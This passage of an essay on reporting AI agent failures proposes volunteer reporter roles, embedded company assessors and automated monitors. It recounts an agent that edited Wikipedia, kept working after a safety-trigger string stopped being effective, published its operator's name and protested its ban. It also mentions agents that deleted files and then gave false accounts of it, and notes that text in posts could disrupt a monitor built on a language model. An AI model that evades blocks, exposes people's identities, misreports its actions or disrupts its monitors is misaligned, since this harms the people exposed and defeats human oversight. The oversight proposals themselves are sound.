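Wikipedia divides the work among many volunteers. Patrollers review every new article, editors bring problems to public noticeboards, and since 2023 a group called WikiProject AI Cleanup has dealt with chatbot-generated text. The group also keeps a guide to help editors recognize the signs of AI writing.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how these arrangements dealt with an AI agent. In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles about AI safety and forecasting. Patrollers recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The account then admitted it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. Days later the agent returned to its own discussion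 page, the only place it could still edit, and named its supposed operator. The string no longer stopped it, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent tried to file a conduct complaint against an editor and blogged about the ban. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the blog.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent at the Administrators' Noticeboard, and that account was soon blocked too. The system worked quickly because somebody had the task of checking new articles and an administrator could act on what they found. An agent that makes small changes to old articles at a human pace would be harder to catch.

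The Wikipedian doesn't mention anyone reporting either agent to the company behind its model. Reporting an agent on a noticeboard can get its account blocked but can't change the model. Anthropic may have had nothing to fix, since the operator may have wanted the agent to write articles, but publishing a person's name unasked looks more like an AI failure. Someone in the AI Cleanup project could take on the job of forwarding such cases to those companies.

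### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. They are designated reporters of a kind, because in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had listed reporting incidents among such assessors' tasks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment and workspace.

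According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted.

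OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

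NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors.

An assessor with access to the right transcripts in June might have spotted the messages on DSEWiki before any outside researcher did. But assessors inside a company can't see Ines's thread or a model running on her computer. They could help a forum by checking whether the company had recorded a report and how it responded. Transluce's listed terms don't include that task, and the company would have to agree to add it.

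### A role for a volunteer forum

The forum could adopt terms like these.

| Term | What the forum agrees |
|---|---|
| What to watch | Threads that members tag as AI failures, plus a search twice a week for words such as "deleted" and "ignored" |
| When to report | When an agent breaks an instruction, gives a false account of its actions, or changes a file, account or website outside its task; or when three members describe the same problem. Nobody has to have suffered harm. |
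| How soon | Within seven days, or one day if people are losing data or the agent is acting on other people's systems |
| To whom | The maker of the agent and the developer of the model; the hosting site too, for a downloaded model; the FLARE-AI form if the right recipient is unclear; a copy to a public database |
| Public log | Date, system, recipient and any reply, without members' names; only the company and date if an attacker could use the flaw |
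| Deputy | Checks the log weekly, reports anything still waiting after seven days, and handles cases in which the reporter has a connection to the company |
| Rotation | Three months as deputy, three as reporter, six off |
| Legal cover | The reporter follows each company's disclosure policy, doesn't test systems without permission and asks members before sending their logs. A university or non-profit sends the reports in its own name. |
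| Other members | May still report directly, and tell the reporter when they do |

These terms address the reasons people stayed silent in Ines's thread. Tomas no longer feels that the job belongs equally to a thousand people. Amira doesn't have to decide whether the deletion is normal, because a false account is enough to justify a report, however many people joke about it. Joon can give Tomas the details without being named. The failure can be reported even though Ines lost only an hour, because the rule doesn't require harm.

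The log keeps members from trusting Tomas too much, since they can see which failures he hasn't reported. It also shows which companies reply. A flaw that an attacker could use needs more discretion, so the forum should move any details members have posted out of the public thread.

The host organisation needs to agree in advance, since its name will be on reports that some companies won't like. It can check that a log contains no passwords or code belonging to an employer, and give the reporter someone to ask for legal advice. It can't waive an employer's rights over Ines's log or stop a company from suing. The terms should say that the reporter is a volunteer who doesn't promise to catch every failure, although how far that protects Tomas would depend on local law.

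The forum could estimate s by planting harmless failures on dates that the moderators keep from the reporter. If Tomas reported 17 out of 20, his measured rate would be 85 per cent, but his true rate could be from about 62 to 97 per cent. Showing that a rate of 85 per cent was above 80 would take about 200 planted failures, so a small forum would learn more from reading the threads he missed.

### A site with one moderator

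Formally designating a reporter would not have helped on DSEWiki, because its moderator was already dealing with the agents' posts alone. The moderator needed a way to recognise the posts as an AI failure and an obvious place to report them.

Suppose a lone moderator always feels responsible but has a 10 per cent chance of recognising such a post and, having recognised it, a 50 per cent chance of finding a recipient. Then s is 5 per cent. Giving the moderator an address would raise s to 10 per cent. A guide that raised the chance of recognition to 60 per cent would instead raise s to 30 per cent, and doing both would raise it to 60 per cent.

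The guide could be short. Warning signs on DSEWiki included a sudden burst of edits on a nearly dead site, user names that mentioned an AI company, and new copies of pages under names that would be deleted last. None of these proves that an agent is at work, so whoever receives the reports would have to accept them from people who aren't sure what they have seen. A company's security team is unlikely to welcome such reports, and the moderator wouldn't know which company to write to.

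Small sites could share a reporter instead. If ten wikis receive similar posts and each owner independently has a 10 per cent chance of recognising them, at least one owner will do so about 65 per cent of the time. That helps the others only if the owners are in contact. A shared reporter could compare messages from several owners and notice the same phrases on different sites, as the volunteers did in September. An association of wiki operators or a hosting company could run the service. Owners would have to forward odd traffic before deleting it, so forwarding should take no more than pasting a link and attaching a copy of the page.

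### Exhaustion and capture

Suppose members describe 12 reportable failures a month, each report takes an hour, and searching the threads takes another hour a week. Tomas would then spend about 16 hours a month on the role. He gains from reporting a failure if the fix is worth 10 points to him, but many of the failures will be in agents he doesn't use. If fixing one of those is worth only 1 point to him and the effort of reporting it is still 2 points, he loses a point by reporting it.

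People in that position tend to do less over time, often without telling anyone. If Tomas's success rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent over a year and the others kept relying on him, the share of failures that go unreported would rise from 10 to 40 per cent. Rotating the job limits this, since with four people each would be the reporter for only three months a year. A small payment from the forum's donations or a hosting site could also help. A forum's reporter should also be able to stop for a month, as curl's maintainers did, provided the break is recorded in the log and the deputy or the other members take over.

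Capture is harder to notice because a captured reporter may still look busy. Tomas might begin to find the company's explanations convincing because he hopes for a job there, enjoys early access to its models or has become friends with its staff. In the extreme case of the xz backdoor, the maintainer who explained away the odd warnings had planted the backdoor. On the Polish trains, too, the woman the student trusted with her coat was the thief, and three witnesses often said nothing.

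Critics of the embedded assessors raise a milder version of this worry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the October announcement, argued that METR has too few staff, depends on authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties are a reason to have several assessors from different organisations, though they don't show that METR's findings are biased. A forum can choose a deputy who has a different employer from the reporter, ask both people to declare gifts and job applications, and let members write to companies directly.

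### Automated monitors as helpers

A program could do much of the searching. Suppose a forum has 1,000 new threads a week, ten of which describe real failures, and the program flags nine of those ten and 5 per cent of the rest. Tomas would read about 59 threads instead of 1,000, and about one in seven would describe a real failure. The program could also group threads about the same flaw and fill in the version number and date.

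Tomas should still read some of the threads the monitor doesn't flag, to find out what it misses. If the monitor relies on a language model, text in a post may also affect it. An editor stopped the agent on Wikipedia with a string of characters, and the same string in a forum thread might stop a monitor built on the same model. The monitor should therefore alert Tomas whenever it fails to finish processing a thread.

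The monitor shouldn't send reports by itself. Companies already receive more machine-written reports than they can check, and a report from someone with a public record of accuracy is more likely to get read. If Tomas forwards everything the monitor flags, he will soon lose that advantage.
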